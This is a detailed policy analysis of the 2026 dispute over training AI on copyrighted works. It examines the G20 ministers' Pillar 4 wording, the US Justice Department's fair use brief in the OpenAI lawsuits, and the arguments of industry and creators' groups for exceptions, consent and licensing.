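Some copyright proposals are closer to regulation, such as a law requiring developers to disclose which works they trained on. Developers would call this a new burden. Rightsholders could answer that it fits the principle because it fills a gap in the existing framework, where an author can't enforce her rights if she can't find out whether a company copied her book. That argument seems sound, so the principle gives developers little basis for opposing disclosure rules.

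Two other items could help either side. The ministers aim to update existing frameworks when evidence shows that requirements are "no longer appropriately calibrated" to the technology. A developer might cite this against copyright rules written for photocopiers, and a publisher might cite it against an exception written before chatbots. The ministers also ask governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". That favours fewer restrictions, but it is one factor "among other factors", and it concerns using the technology more than building it. A country whose law keeps developers from training models there can still let its hospitals and schools use models trained elsewhere.

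The principles also have their own version of the deferral in Pillar 4. The ministers say that members should apply them "in a flexible manner", recognising each member's legal framework and national circumstances. The principles add very little on AI training to the statement itself, where the ministers dealt with copyright separately and specifically.

The United States also asked members to create no new bodies to oversee AI. A Bloomberg story in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), reported that the principles call on countries to avoid such bodies, but the published text does not contain that request. The ministers aim to use existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and to rely on existing legal frameworks "where possible". A country could therefore set up an AI regulator, or a tribunal to fix licence fees for training, without contradicting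 the principles. On both copyright and oversight bodies, the American position was less qualified than the text that all the members could accept.

### A failed call or a partial gain

The American call failed, judging by the wording the ministers agreed on. Lutnick had asked them to embrace two named doctrines, but they named neither. They put consent first in the sentence where those doctrines might have gone, and mentioned remuneration in the next paragraph. The United States had been in a good position to get the wording it wanted, since it was the host, had proposed statements of its own and had left out South Africa, whose presidency had put consent and compensation on record.

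The case for a partial gain is that the ministers did not ask any member to require licences, make developers disclose their sources or adopt a consent rule. They also gave exceptions a "critical role" that was not in the G20's 2024 wording on copyright. Nothing they agreed contradicts the US government's position in court. On the day of the speech, the Justice Department filed a brief in support of OpenAI, which newspapers are suing over the training of its models. If the ministers had agreed that AI training needs prior consent, the newspapers' lawyers could have cited the agreement from the Commerce Department's own meeting against the Justice Department.

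Pillar 4 is clearly closer to the American position than the culture ministers' 2024 declaration, since it leaves out that declaration's references to training, transparency and WIPO. The digital ministers' declaration at Maceió is a fairer comparison, because culture ministers speak for the creative sector, and commerce and technology ministers were always likely to write something different. The Maceió declaration said nothing specific about copyright, so Pillar 4 gives both sides something new, though "prior and express consent" is the more specific of the two phrases.

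How much the United States conceded depends on the wording of its unpublished draft. If it called on members to adopt fair use, it gave up a lot in the negotiations. If it only asked them to acknowledge exceptions, it got what it asked for in exchange for accepting a phrase about consent, and Lutnick's speech went further than his own negotiators had.

Based on the published evidence, the call failed to change other countries' positions but succeeded in defending the American one. The defence was probably easier. Under the consensus rule, the United States could have kept a licensing requirement out of the text without making a speech, but it needed the other countries' agreement to include fair use.

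Most coverage did not examine this. Bloomberg called the outcome a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley, referring to the Carolina Principles. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, summarised Pillar 4 as an agreement that existing frameworks should continue to protect creators while preserving opportunities for AI development. That is firmer than the original, in which IP frameworks "can support" creators, and it omits consent and exceptions. A summary with MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) describes a pledge to cooperate on IP, but the closest wording in Pillar 4 only encourages helping developing countries build capacity.

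### The Miami summit

The leaders had not taken up copyright by early December 2026, and no draft text on it for their Miami summit appears to be public. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of articles for the meeting, lists three themes on its cover: economic growth, affordable energy and innovation through technology. The last includes "super intelligence" and digital innovation "that benefits everyone". Creators' rights could come up there, but they are not an obvious part of that theme.

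There are reasons to expect little on copyright from the Miami summit. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that the United States had thinned out the agenda, and sources described the event as a setting for a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The hosts can also offer the leaders the completed Carolina Principles, which they could endorse without discussing copyright.

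The precedent from 2024 supports the same conclusion. That year, the leaders reduced a detailed passage from their culture ministers to a call for more discussion. Pillar 4 is already vague, so there is less to cut. A leader who wanted to add "fair use" or remove "consent" would have to renegotiate a sentence that every delegation has accepted. It would be easier to leave copyright out or to welcome the ministers' statement as a whole.

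## The case for training without permission

The US administration, AI companies and their trade bodies hold that developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, and many copyright scholars agree. They reason that copyright protects an author's expression, such as the particular words of an article, while training takes facts and general patterns, which nobody owns.

The fullest official version of this argument is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in the lawsuits that news publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI in New York. The government is not a party to the lawsuits, but federal law lets it give a court its view without asking permission. The department filed the brief late on 1 September 2026, and it became public on 2 September, the day of Lutnick's speech. CTV News gives the later date as the filing date.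 According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), the government appears not to have given its view in the AI training cases before.

The technology industry had been asking for this. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that the Justice Department file statements of interest calling training fair use, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. That October, the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group with funding from technology companies, asked Trump to have the Justice and Commerce departments intervene in the class actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

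### Training as a transformative use

The department begins with the purpose of copyright. The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and the Supreme Court has treated authors' income as a means to that end. If public knowledge comes first, fair use is part of how copyright is meant to work, and courts should hesitate to read it narrowly. Law professors who supported Meta in a similar case started from the same point in their *Amicus Brief of IP Law Professors* (2025), arguing that fair use is about producing knowledge and not about fairness in general.

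The department next considers the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying. A newspaper publishes an article to inform or entertain readers, while a developer copies it to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a sketch. The department calls this use "extraordinarily transformative". It relies on two California rulings from 2025: Alsup's in the Anthropic case, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative.

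The department also relies on *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. Google had copied thousands of lines of Oracle's code exactly, so that programmers could use commands they already knew to write phone software. The court excused this because it helped people create new programs. The department argues that copying text to teach a model how language works is at least as transformative. The comparison offers OpenAI limited support, because the court stressed that the code was functional and far from the core of copyright, while novels and much journalism are close to it.

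OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed three days later against the book authors, also argues that the purpose of training is to produce a model that has learned general patterns, and that a stored copy of someone's novel would not help. During training, OpenAI regularly tests the model on text it has held back, and it says the result is its main measure of how well training is going. A model that had only memorised its training data would do badly on this test. OpenAI adds that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, or seven in ten million, reproduced text from the authors' books. That figure comes from a defendant and covers only the books in the case.

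*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, traces AI training to university research. It argues that courts should ask whether training at a university has a fair use purpose. If it does, a company that trains a model to create better AI can claim the same purpose, although its use is commercial.

The department gives little weight to whether the use is commercial. It points out that news reporting, criticism and most of the other uses Congress listed as examples of fair use are usually done for profit. Alsup counted the nature of the work against Anthropic, but the department thinks this factor probably favours OpenAI, because a court should consider it in light of the purpose of the copying. On the amount taken, the department accepts that developers copy whole works but says that what matters is how much of them reaches the public.

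### Training judged apart from output

The department then asks the court to judge training without regard to what the finished model produces. It cites the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, which requires courts to examine the specific use a plaintiff complains about. The same copy can be lawful for one purpose and not for another. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court held that taping a television programme to watch at home was fair use, but warned that selling the tape might not be. In the Google Books case, an appeals court separately assessed Google's search function, the short extracts it displayed and the digital copies it gave to libraries.

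The department concedes that a model's output may infringe copyright if it reconstructs an article. But it says such outputs do not affect whether training was fair, and that a small number of them could not justify a remedy that shut down training.

Much of the case depends on judging training separately from output. The public never sees the copies a developer makes for training, so a court that looks only at those copies will struggle to see how they could replace anyone's book or newspaper. If it also looks at output, it can consider everything that ChatGPT tells its users.

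Matthew Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), welcomes most of the department's brief, which tracks the theory of "non-expressive use" that he has defended for more than a decade. He mainly disagrees with its separation of training from output, which he finds "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a developer who trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and then sells a system that reliably produces new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He argues that it would be artificial to say that those stories reveal nothing about the copying that made them possible.

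Sag would still analyse training and output separately, but he would let the developer's handling of outputs affect the judgment on training. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would object, since a general model that kept reproducing its training data would be a very expensive way to make copies. But the concession could matter in court, because it gives publishers a reason to present evidence about ChatGPT's answers even when the question is whether training was fair. The dispute would then depend on how often the model copies.

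The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither OpenAI nor the New York Times. It argued that training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The department also leaves aside how developers obtain the works, saying that each stage may raise its own copyright questions and that it addresses only training. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on collections of books from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and argues that the downloading and the training were a single transformative use. That argument fits poorly with the government's approach, because the defence then separates output from training but treats downloading as part of it. A defender could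 answer that downloading is a necessary step towards training while output comes afterwards, but Alsup did not accept that a later fair use excused Anthropic's pirated library.

### Market harm

On the fourth factor, the Department of Justice argues that market harm counts only when a copy gives readers enough of the author's expression to substitute for the original. A model may well help someone write a rival article on the same subject. On this view, if that article does not closely resemble the original, the original loses readers to ordinary competition, which copyright has never protected against.

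Its main target is a theory called market dilution. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria suggested that AI could flood the market with competing books and so weaken people's incentive to write, even if none of the new books copied an old one. He thought developers would therefore often have to pay. He ruled for Meta anyway, so these remarks did not decide the case and do not bind other judges. The Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report. The theory is also central to two recent lawsuits by book publishers against Google and Meta (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

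The department calls the theory "deeply flawed" and gives the example of Joan Didion. As a teenager, she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and she later sold books in the same market as his. The department argues that if learning from a work and then competing with it were one continuous use, Didion would have owed Hemingway money each time she published.

The example shows that learning from a rival is not infringement, but it doesn't address scale. Chhabria treated AI differently because it can flood a market in a way one novelist cannot. The department replies that if the technology calls for new copyright principles, elected representatives should write them. Yet in March the White House had asked Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision on training. Together, these positions leave authors who fear dilution with nowhere to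 take their complaint for now.

Publishers also claim the licence fees that developers did not pay as a more direct loss. OpenAI calls this argument circular. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for permission, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would weigh against every fair use. A court must first decide whether the owner was entitled to charge for this kind of use. Alsup and Chhabria both held that authors were not, while the Copyright Office disagreed. OpenAI's objection is strong against counting fees that exist only in theory, but weaker once developers are paying some publishers for training data.

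Finally, the department weighs the public benefits of language models, as *Google v. Oracle* allows. It says that the models help scientists, let small publications compete with large ones and are used at the *New York Times* itself. It concludes that these benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm". But it counts all the benefits, even though some would exist if developers had to pay. It does not compare the models that free training makes possible with those that licensed training would, which is the relevant comparison.

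### The cost of paid licences

The Department of Justice expects a licensing requirement to hurt competition. It argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which would make them an "oligopoly". The money would go mostly to established media companies, because they own the largest archives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that often opposes large technology companies, also warns that the copyright suits could leave AI to an oligopoly.

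This argument is stronger for start-ups than for OpenAI, which could probably afford licences more easily. It also depends on how fees are set. A large upfront payment would keep small developers out, but a share of revenue would cost them little until they had customers.

In a footnote, the department declines to say whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible, saying only that paid licensing would at least "hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that Vivek Shah, the chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, which is also suing OpenAI, has called the government's reasoning muddled. The department's positions are compatible, since a licensing requirement can be workable and still do damage. But by not taking a position on feasibility, the department gives up what many in the industry consider their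 best argument, that licensing on this scale is impossible.

Sag makes this point better than the department does. He writes that licensing can work for millions of rights, as ASCAP, the American society that licenses songwriters' music, has shown, but he does not think it can work for billions. To illustrate the scale, he noted in an earlier submission to the White House that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes. On a generous estimate, the print edition of the *New York Times* amounts to about 1.8 million tokens a week, so it would take roughly 158,000 years of issues to match Llama 3's training set.

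OpenAI argues from the same numbers that each work is such a small part of the whole that finding its owner and agreeing a price would cost far more than the work adds to the model. It concludes that a market in licences for ordinary books would never develop, whatever the law said, and that developers would buy access to a few valuable collections and do without the rest.

If each work adds almost nothing, a developer loses almost nothing by leaving out the works of authors who object. Scale is therefore a good reason not to require prior consent for everything, but it does little to justify refusing an opt-out. OpenAI already offers a limited opt-out. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says website owners have ways to tell the company's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, whether their content may be used for training.

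The department also notes that publishers can still sell developers things that fair use does not provide, such as real-time news and paywalled articles. This softens the effect on newspapers more than on novelists, who have no daily supply of new text to sell.

### National security and China

The security argument is that the military and the intelligence services need advanced AI, for uses from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, and that America's adversaries want the same capabilities. A legal rule that makes AI much harder to develop in the United States therefore helps adversaries "who are not so encumbered".

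The Justice Department's brief mentions "foreign adversaries" and countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property law, but it does not name China, although NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path* reports that it refers to China. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI urged the government to avoid "forfeiting our AI lead" to China by preserving American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*.

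The point is plausible, because a developer that ignores copyright saves money and can use more data, but its importance depends on how much licence fees would slow American laboratories, which already spend heavily on chips and electricity. The department gives no estimate of this, and in a footnote it expressly leaves open whether paid licensing would threaten the industry's existence.

National security is also not one of the four fair use factors. The department presents it partly as a public benefit, noting that models can help officials draw conclusions from the facts in news articles. Sag would be surprised if a judge cited security as a reason for interpreting the copyright statute a certain way, but not if it influenced judges without their saying so.

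### Reception in Washington and among scholars

Unnamed sources told Fischer and Flynn that the brief surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, the two federal agencies that know most about the subject. Both agencies declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond. Fischer and Flynn note that career antitrust lawyers sign many such filings, but none signed this one. Its signatories were Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, one of his senior counsels and the head of the department's Civil Division.

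The White House had published the position in March, so it cannot have surprised the agencies. The decision to argue it in court, against the Copyright Office, was new. The department dismisses the office's reasoning on dilution as "threadbare" and says it deserves no deference. It also mentions that the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, whom Trump fired in May 2025, is challenging her removal in court. That dispute makes a lack of consultation easy to explain, but without it the government's most detailed statement on AI and copyright may not reflect the views of its own copyright specialists.

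Woodward called the filing "historic", and supporters of fair use were pleased. Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress told NOTUS that he could not remember the government ever stating its view of fair use so plainly to a court. Brandon Butler, who directs Re:Create, a coalition of libraries and public interest groups, saw a large change from earlier administrations, which had tended to side with the entertainment industry. The copyright lawyer Jonathan Band thought the legal positions "very mainstream" and close to what scholars had said for decades.

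That is fair for the argument about transformative use, which courts had already applied to search engines and plagiarism detectors, but it is less clearly true of the rest. The Copyright Office and a federal judge had both taken dilution seriously, and even Sag, a leading advocate of the mainstream theory, thinks the department separated training and output too sharply.

In July Sam Altman suggested that the federal government might acquire 5% of OpenAI. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told NOTUS that such a stake would align the government's interests with those of the company it was supporting in court. Butler disagreed, arguing that a government that wanted to make OpenAI the permanent winner would do better to let licence fees keep smaller rivals out. No such deal had been made when they spoke.

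Support for OpenAI in court extends beyond the technology industry. On 30 October the company published extracts from 20 supporting briefs. Rijo lists the American Council of the Blind, library associations, the Authors Alliance, several law professors, a composer and a former senator among the signatories. OpenAI chose the extracts and left out the briefs that support the publishers. Some of the signatories are close to the defendants, including AI Progress, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to its own 2025 submission.

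### The argument for exceptions abroad

*Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 paper from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), extends the case for training without permission to countries where American fair use does not apply.

The association calls work-by-work licensing a "practical impossibility" for datasets drawn from the whole internet, and concludes that only a general legal permission would work. It also says that some countries already have a legal basis for training, while the United Kingdom, Australia and India are considering rules that are more restrictive or less certain. A company that works in all of these countries must find out what each allows. The association argues that this raises costs, makes it harder to develop and deploy AI across borders, and encourages companies to move to more permissive countries.

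It makes several requests of the US government, which together amount to what it wants from governments abroad:

- Foreign laws should clearly authorise "non-expressive copying" for AI training, through a text and data mining exception or an equivalent rule.
- They may allow "appropriate voluntary safeguards", such as technical controls and ways for rightsholders to reserve their works.
- They should leave licensing to voluntary deals and not make it a condition of training.
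- The United States should seek such rules through bilateral talks and, where appropriate, binding trade agreements, and should treat restrictive copyright regimes as non-tariff barriers to trade.

The association's request is more precise and more flexible than Lutnick's appeal to embrace fair use. A country with a closed list of exceptions could satisfy it by adding one. The association also accepts some form of opt-out, although "voluntary" leaves unclear whether developers would have to respect it, as they must in the EU.

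The point about trade matters most in practice. If Washington classed a consent rule as a trade barrier, it could demand concessions from the country that adopted it, which it could not do on the basis of a G20 statement. The association says American negotiators promoted flexible copyright exceptions in the Trans-Pacific Partnership but did not get them broadly adopted. It recommends pursuing statements of principle through the OECD, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC, and does not mention the G20.

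The association's complaint about differing laws supports a common rule, but not specifically a permissive one. Companies would gain certainty from any shared rule, including one that required them to pay. The case for a permissive rule therefore depends on the other two arguments, that licensing is impractical and that developers might leave. The argument about developers leaving is strongest for a country acting alone. A government that permits training may attract developers from a neighbour that does not, but if every G20 member permitted it, none would gain this advantage over the others, and the main beneficiaries would be the companies, wherever they were based.

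AI companies have made the case abroad themselves. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman defended training on news articles as consistent with the American principle of fair use, according to Bizz Buzz's *Defends AI use of copyright news content* (2026). Fair use is a doctrine of American law and does not determine what Indian law allows, which is why the association wants clear exceptions in other countries' statutes.

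### The brief and the G20 call

Lutnick spoke to the G20 less than a day after the Justice Department filed its brief, and the two messages clearly express one policy. No published source shows that officials coordinated them. The Reuters story on CTV News says the department acted "separately", and ChatGPT Is Eating the World says only that Lutnick's support for fair use "coincides" with the brief. The filing reportedly surprised the Patent and Trademark Office, which is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department. That is weak evidence against close coordination, since Lutnick's office could have known about the filing even if the agency did not. The court's timetable is enough to explain the brief's date, because the parties' main motions were due on 4 September.

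The two messages had different audiences. The department wrote for Judge Sidney Stein, who has to apply American law, and most of its argument rests on the US Constitution and American precedents, which have no authority in Germany or Brazil. It also appeals to national advantage, quoting Trump's policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Lutnick told the ministers that the American proposals reflected ideals they all shared. He could hardly have used the security argument at Chapel Hill, where the Chinese minister was a participant and other governments had no reason to want American dominance.

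The department says training language models on text is generally fair use, and it does not specifically address training on music or film. Lutnick's appeal covered creators of every kind, but he left the answer to depend on each country's circumstances.

Neither message is binding, but the brief is more likely to have legal consequences. Stein can ignore it or adopt its reasoning in a judgment that higher courts would then review. Defendants in other cases can cite it. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company in a copyright dispute with Thomson Reuters, promptly told a federal appeals court about it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that in October the news publishers urged Stein not to rule that training is fair use. The parties were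 still waiting for his decision at the start of November.

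## The case for consent and payment, and how creators' groups responded

Most organisations of authors, musicians, publishers and news companies want developers to ask permission before training on copyrighted works and to pay for using them. They argued for this throughout 2026, in court and in letters to governments, but none appears to have commented publicly on Lutnick's G20 appeal or on Pillar 4.

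### Control over one's work

The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers in the United States, ranks control above payment. When the White House science office asked the public in autumn 2025 which federal rules were holding back AI, the Authors Guild (2025) expected technology companies to name copyright. It objected that the companies wanted to take books without permission or payment and, "most importantly", without giving creators any control.

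This ranking has a practical reason. A writer who can refuse can also set a price, choose which company gets the book, or insist that the model not imitate her, none of which she could do with only a right to a fee. Some writers would refuse at any price because they do not want to help build a machine that writes novels.

Many groups reject an opt-out for the same reason. In October, the News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade association for American publishers, posted a letter to Australia's prime minister from a coalition of rightsholders. The coalition objected to "flipping the default" so that developers may take works unless the owner acts, and it called opt-out registries burdensome and robots.txt unworkable. Robots.txt is a file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. It covers only the site that hosts it, which is a serious problem even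 for people who think an opt-out is fair in principle. If someone pastes an article into a forum or uploads a pirated novel, a developer can collect the text there even if the author withheld it on the original site.

A problem with requiring prior consent is that developers would have to leave out works whose owners they cannot trace. Supporters can answer that developers should train on works they can license and works whose copyright has expired. How good a model they could build from those works is a factual question.

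### Payment, competition and licences

Creators' groups argue that AI developers, who pay for chips, electricity and engineers, should also pay for the writing and music without which there would be no models. In a 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, AI companies were accused of seeking "a special government exemption" despite their "substantial revenues and available funds". That March, Hollywood figures organising a letter told potential signatories that OpenAI and Google wanted to remove "all legal protections" in copyright law for AI training (Euronews, 2025). This overstated at least OpenAI's request, which was for the freedom to train on copyrighted works.

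Many writers have little income to lose. The Authors Guild reports that authors' median income fell by 42% between 2009 and 2018, and full-time authors earned a median of just over $20,000 from writing in 2022. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it cannot explain either figure.

Music companies have relied most heavily on the argument about competition from AI output. On 30 March 2026 eight organisations, including the Recording Industry Association of America and the National Music Publishers' Association, asked a California court to let them support music publishers who are suing Anthropic. Their law firm, Pryor Cashman, says generative AI can produce vast quantities of songs and lyrics that compete directly with human work and divert listeners' attention. This is the market dilution theory that the Justice Department attacked in its brief. The theory suits music better than news, because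 someone who wants quiet piano music to study by may not care whether a person composed it, while someone who wants to know what happened in a courtroom needs a reporter who was there.

Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, president of CISAC, an international body for creators' royalty societies, conceded much of this in June. He told CISAC's general assembly about a recent study in which listeners found AI music more exciting than human music. "In a blind test, the machine wins," he said, according to Complete Music Update's *CISAC sets out objectives for protecting human creativity* (2026). He also admitted to using AI in his own work. His concession strengthens the economic argument, because better machine-made songs can take more of the audience, but it makes the moral argument harder. Ulvaeus based the moral argument on the claim that a human song is "testimony, a life lived".

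Creators' groups also point to licences that developers have already bought. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed service with it, and Warner Music later settled with Udio too. Such deals help answer OpenAI's objection that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular, since some developers now pay those fees.

Ulvaeus weakened that answer somewhat when he warned that if Suno, another AI music company, won its fair use case in Massachusetts, "every licensing deal in the AI music space collapses". If he is right, developers are paying because they might lose in court. But most copyright markets depend on the law in this way. Cinemas, for example, would stop paying for films if they could legally show them for free. The deals do show that a developer can license a large music catalogue from a single owner, but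 they are weaker evidence that one could license the open web, where millions of people own the rights.

### Transparency about training data

Authors can't refuse or charge for a use they don't know about. Much of what they do know, such as OpenAI's use of books from Library Genesis, comes from lawsuits, which are an expensive way to find out whether a company copied a book. More than 400 artists and music industry figures, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, urged the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, to back transparency requirements, according to Music Business Worldwide's *‘Landmark’ declaration signed at CISAC General Assembly*. In May 2025 Ulvaeus led a delegation to Brussels to defend the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

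Disclosure is the easiest of the creators' demands to reconcile with the American position, because a country could decide that training is fair use and still make developers list their sources. Developers would probably object that the list is a trade secret, and Lutnick asked the G20 to protect trade secrets as well.

### Responses to the G20 call

No statement on the Chapel Hill appeal or Pillar 4 has been found from the Authors Guild, the Copyright Alliance, the Human Artistry Campaign, CISAC, the News/Media Alliance or IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide. Some of them may have commented less prominently, in a newsletter or to their members. The Authors Guild's list of its work on AI includes steps it took in September in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but the latest lobbying entry is a visit to Congress in June 2026.

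No group seems to have explained its silence, so the reasons suggested here are guesses. The groups do care about foreign law. In October and November several of them, including IFPI, urged Australia's government not to loosen its copyright rules. *Global music industry body warns Australia against weakening AI copyright law* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes IFPI's warning. The groups may have considered a government that is weighing legislation a more urgent target than a group of ministers whose text changes no law. Pillar 4 also gave creators little to attack, since the ministers had written "prior and express consent" into it. American groups also had the Justice Department's brief to deal with that day, and the main motions in the OpenAI lawsuits were due two days later.

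In a statement on 2 September, the *New York Times* accused the administration of a "proposal to let companies take that content without permission or compensation". The newspaper was responding to the administration's court brief, as both *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) and *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Richer, 2026) make clear. The statement could be mistaken for a reply to Lutnick because "proposal" fits a diplomatic appeal better than a court brief.

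### Early responses to the Justice Department's brief

Graham James, a spokesperson for the *Times*, said in that statement that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators "whose work they stole". He said AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly, and that AI needs human-created content to function.

This last point appeals to developers' own interests, since models lose a source of new facts if newspapers close. But each developer does best if it pays nothing while its rivals pay enough to keep newspapers open, so self-interest alone may not produce the payments. That is a reason for a legal rule, at least for news, but a weaker one for old novels, which exist whether or not anyone pays for them now.

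The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs filed a motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, on 4 September (Authors Guild (2026)). They were meeting the court's deadline, so the motion should not be read as a reply to the government. The Guild says newly unsealed briefs show that top executives knew their "mass book piracy" was illegal. This is an allegation, but the government's brief does little to weaken it because the department took no position on how developers obtain books. Judge Stein could accept everything the department argued about training and still rule against OpenAI over the downloads.

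The department wrote only about text, not music, and in a footnote it limited its reasoning to the OpenAI case and related suits. But Music Business Worldwide notes that if a judge adopted that reasoning, record labels could not use a flood of AI songs as proof that training on their recordings was unlawful. The labels could still sue over the songs themselves.

Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, wrote that the department had embraced "an extreme vision of fair use" and broken with the administration's "previously more balanced stance", according to Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog. The administration's position did change, but less than she suggests. The White House had already stated the same view of training in March, though at that time it wanted to leave the decision to the courts.

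The department also showed its dislike of large publishers, writing that licensing requirements would act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media", a phrase Albanese quotes. Fischer and Flynn see the brief as part of a pattern of government interventions in media cases. In 2025, for example, the department supported an antitrust claim that Children's Health Defense, a group known for opposing vaccines, brought against several news outlets. The pattern gives publishers reason to suspect the department's motives, but it does not show that the department's legal arguments are wrong.

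### The publishers' filing of 28 September

Ziff Davis, The Intercept, the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting gave the most detailed reply, in a 21-page filing on 28 September. They told Stein that the government's statement deserved "no weight at all", according to *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), a summary on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. MediaPost's *Newspapers* (2026) quotes a milder request for "little weight".

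The publishers' main complaint was that the department filed days before the parties' motions, and so without the evidence they were about to put before the court. That evidence matters a great deal for the department's claims that licensing would leave AI to an oligopoly and that the benefits of language models far outweigh the harm, because these are factual claims and fair use depends on the facts of each case. It matters little for a purely legal question, such as whether market dilution counts as harm under the statute.

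They also objected that the department had not engaged with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report, including what it said about copying from pirate sources. The department had mentioned the Office only to dismiss its reasoning on dilution, and had not addressed piracy. The complaint is fair, because the Office had studied the same question at length and a judge might expect the government to explain why its own experts were wrong.

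Third, the publishers argued that the brief departed from the White House's March framework, which they said encouraged licensing. This is their weakest argument, because the framework also stated that training does not violate copyright law, and the department quoted that sentence in its brief.

Finally, they argued that licences already exist and that the fees are small next to what developers spend. If so, this answers the department's claim that paying would hamper innovation, at least for a company of OpenAI's size. It is a weaker answer to the worry about start-ups, whose budgets are much smaller.

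The response came only from the news companies, whose complaints differ from those of the book authors. The *Times* accuses OpenAI of using its journalism to build "substitutive products", Richer reports, so it needs to keep ChatGPT's answers in the analysis more than the authors do. By 24 November the authors and OpenAI had finished their written arguments, and the court had next to schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

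### The Paris Commitment

The International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC) adopted the Paris Commitment, an international statement of creators' case, at its general assembly on 4 June 2026, three months before the Chapel Hill meeting. CISAC's members are collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many creators and pass on the royalties. CISAC says it has 227 members in 111 countries, which represent more than 5 million creators and collect over €14 billion a year.

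The declaration has four principles, as Complete Music Update lists them:

1. Human creativity and cultural diversity need protection.
2. AI systems should involve "transparency, licensing and fair remuneration".
3. Collective management, the work that collecting societies do, is important for sustaining creative life.
4. Governments and policymakers need to safeguard creators' rights and cultural expression.

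Only the second principle deals directly with what a developer should do, and it does not mention consent. "Licensing" usually implies permission, but it could also mean a statutory licence. A government could therefore set a fee for AI training, pay it out through collecting societies, and claim to have met all four principles, though many authors would consider that a defeat.

The third principle reflects the interests of CISAC's members, which earn their income by licensing works in bulk and would have little role if each novelist or composer negotiated alone with OpenAI. They also have relevant expertise, since they already track enormous numbers of small uses and pay creators for them.

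The G20 ministers' text and the Commitment overlap only in part. Both mention fair remuneration, but the ministers' text also includes consent, which is not one of CISAC's four principles, and omits transparency and collective management. Representatives of the African Union and WIPO spoke at the assembly in Paris. Nothing suggests that the Commitment influenced the negotiations at Chapel Hill. CISAC cannot enforce the Commitment and is inviting creators and organisations around the world to sign it.

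### Divisions among creators

Some groups agree that creators should be paid but disagree about who should be able to refuse the use of a work. The Authors Guild wants voluntary licences and opposes both new copyright exceptions and compulsory licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members range from film and music companies to photographers, choreographers and fans, took a similar position in its letter to Australia in November. It objected to statutory licences, extended collective licences and quotas for licensing deals, arguing that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and that the voluntary market would disappear.

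Collective licensing can mean several things, and the differences matter to a creator who wants to refuse:

| Model | Whose works it covers | Can a creator refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Members of the society that grants it | Yes, by not joining or not granting the right |
| Extended collective licence | Members and similar creators who never joined | Yes, but non-members must withdraw |
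| Statutory licence | Everyone the law covers | No |

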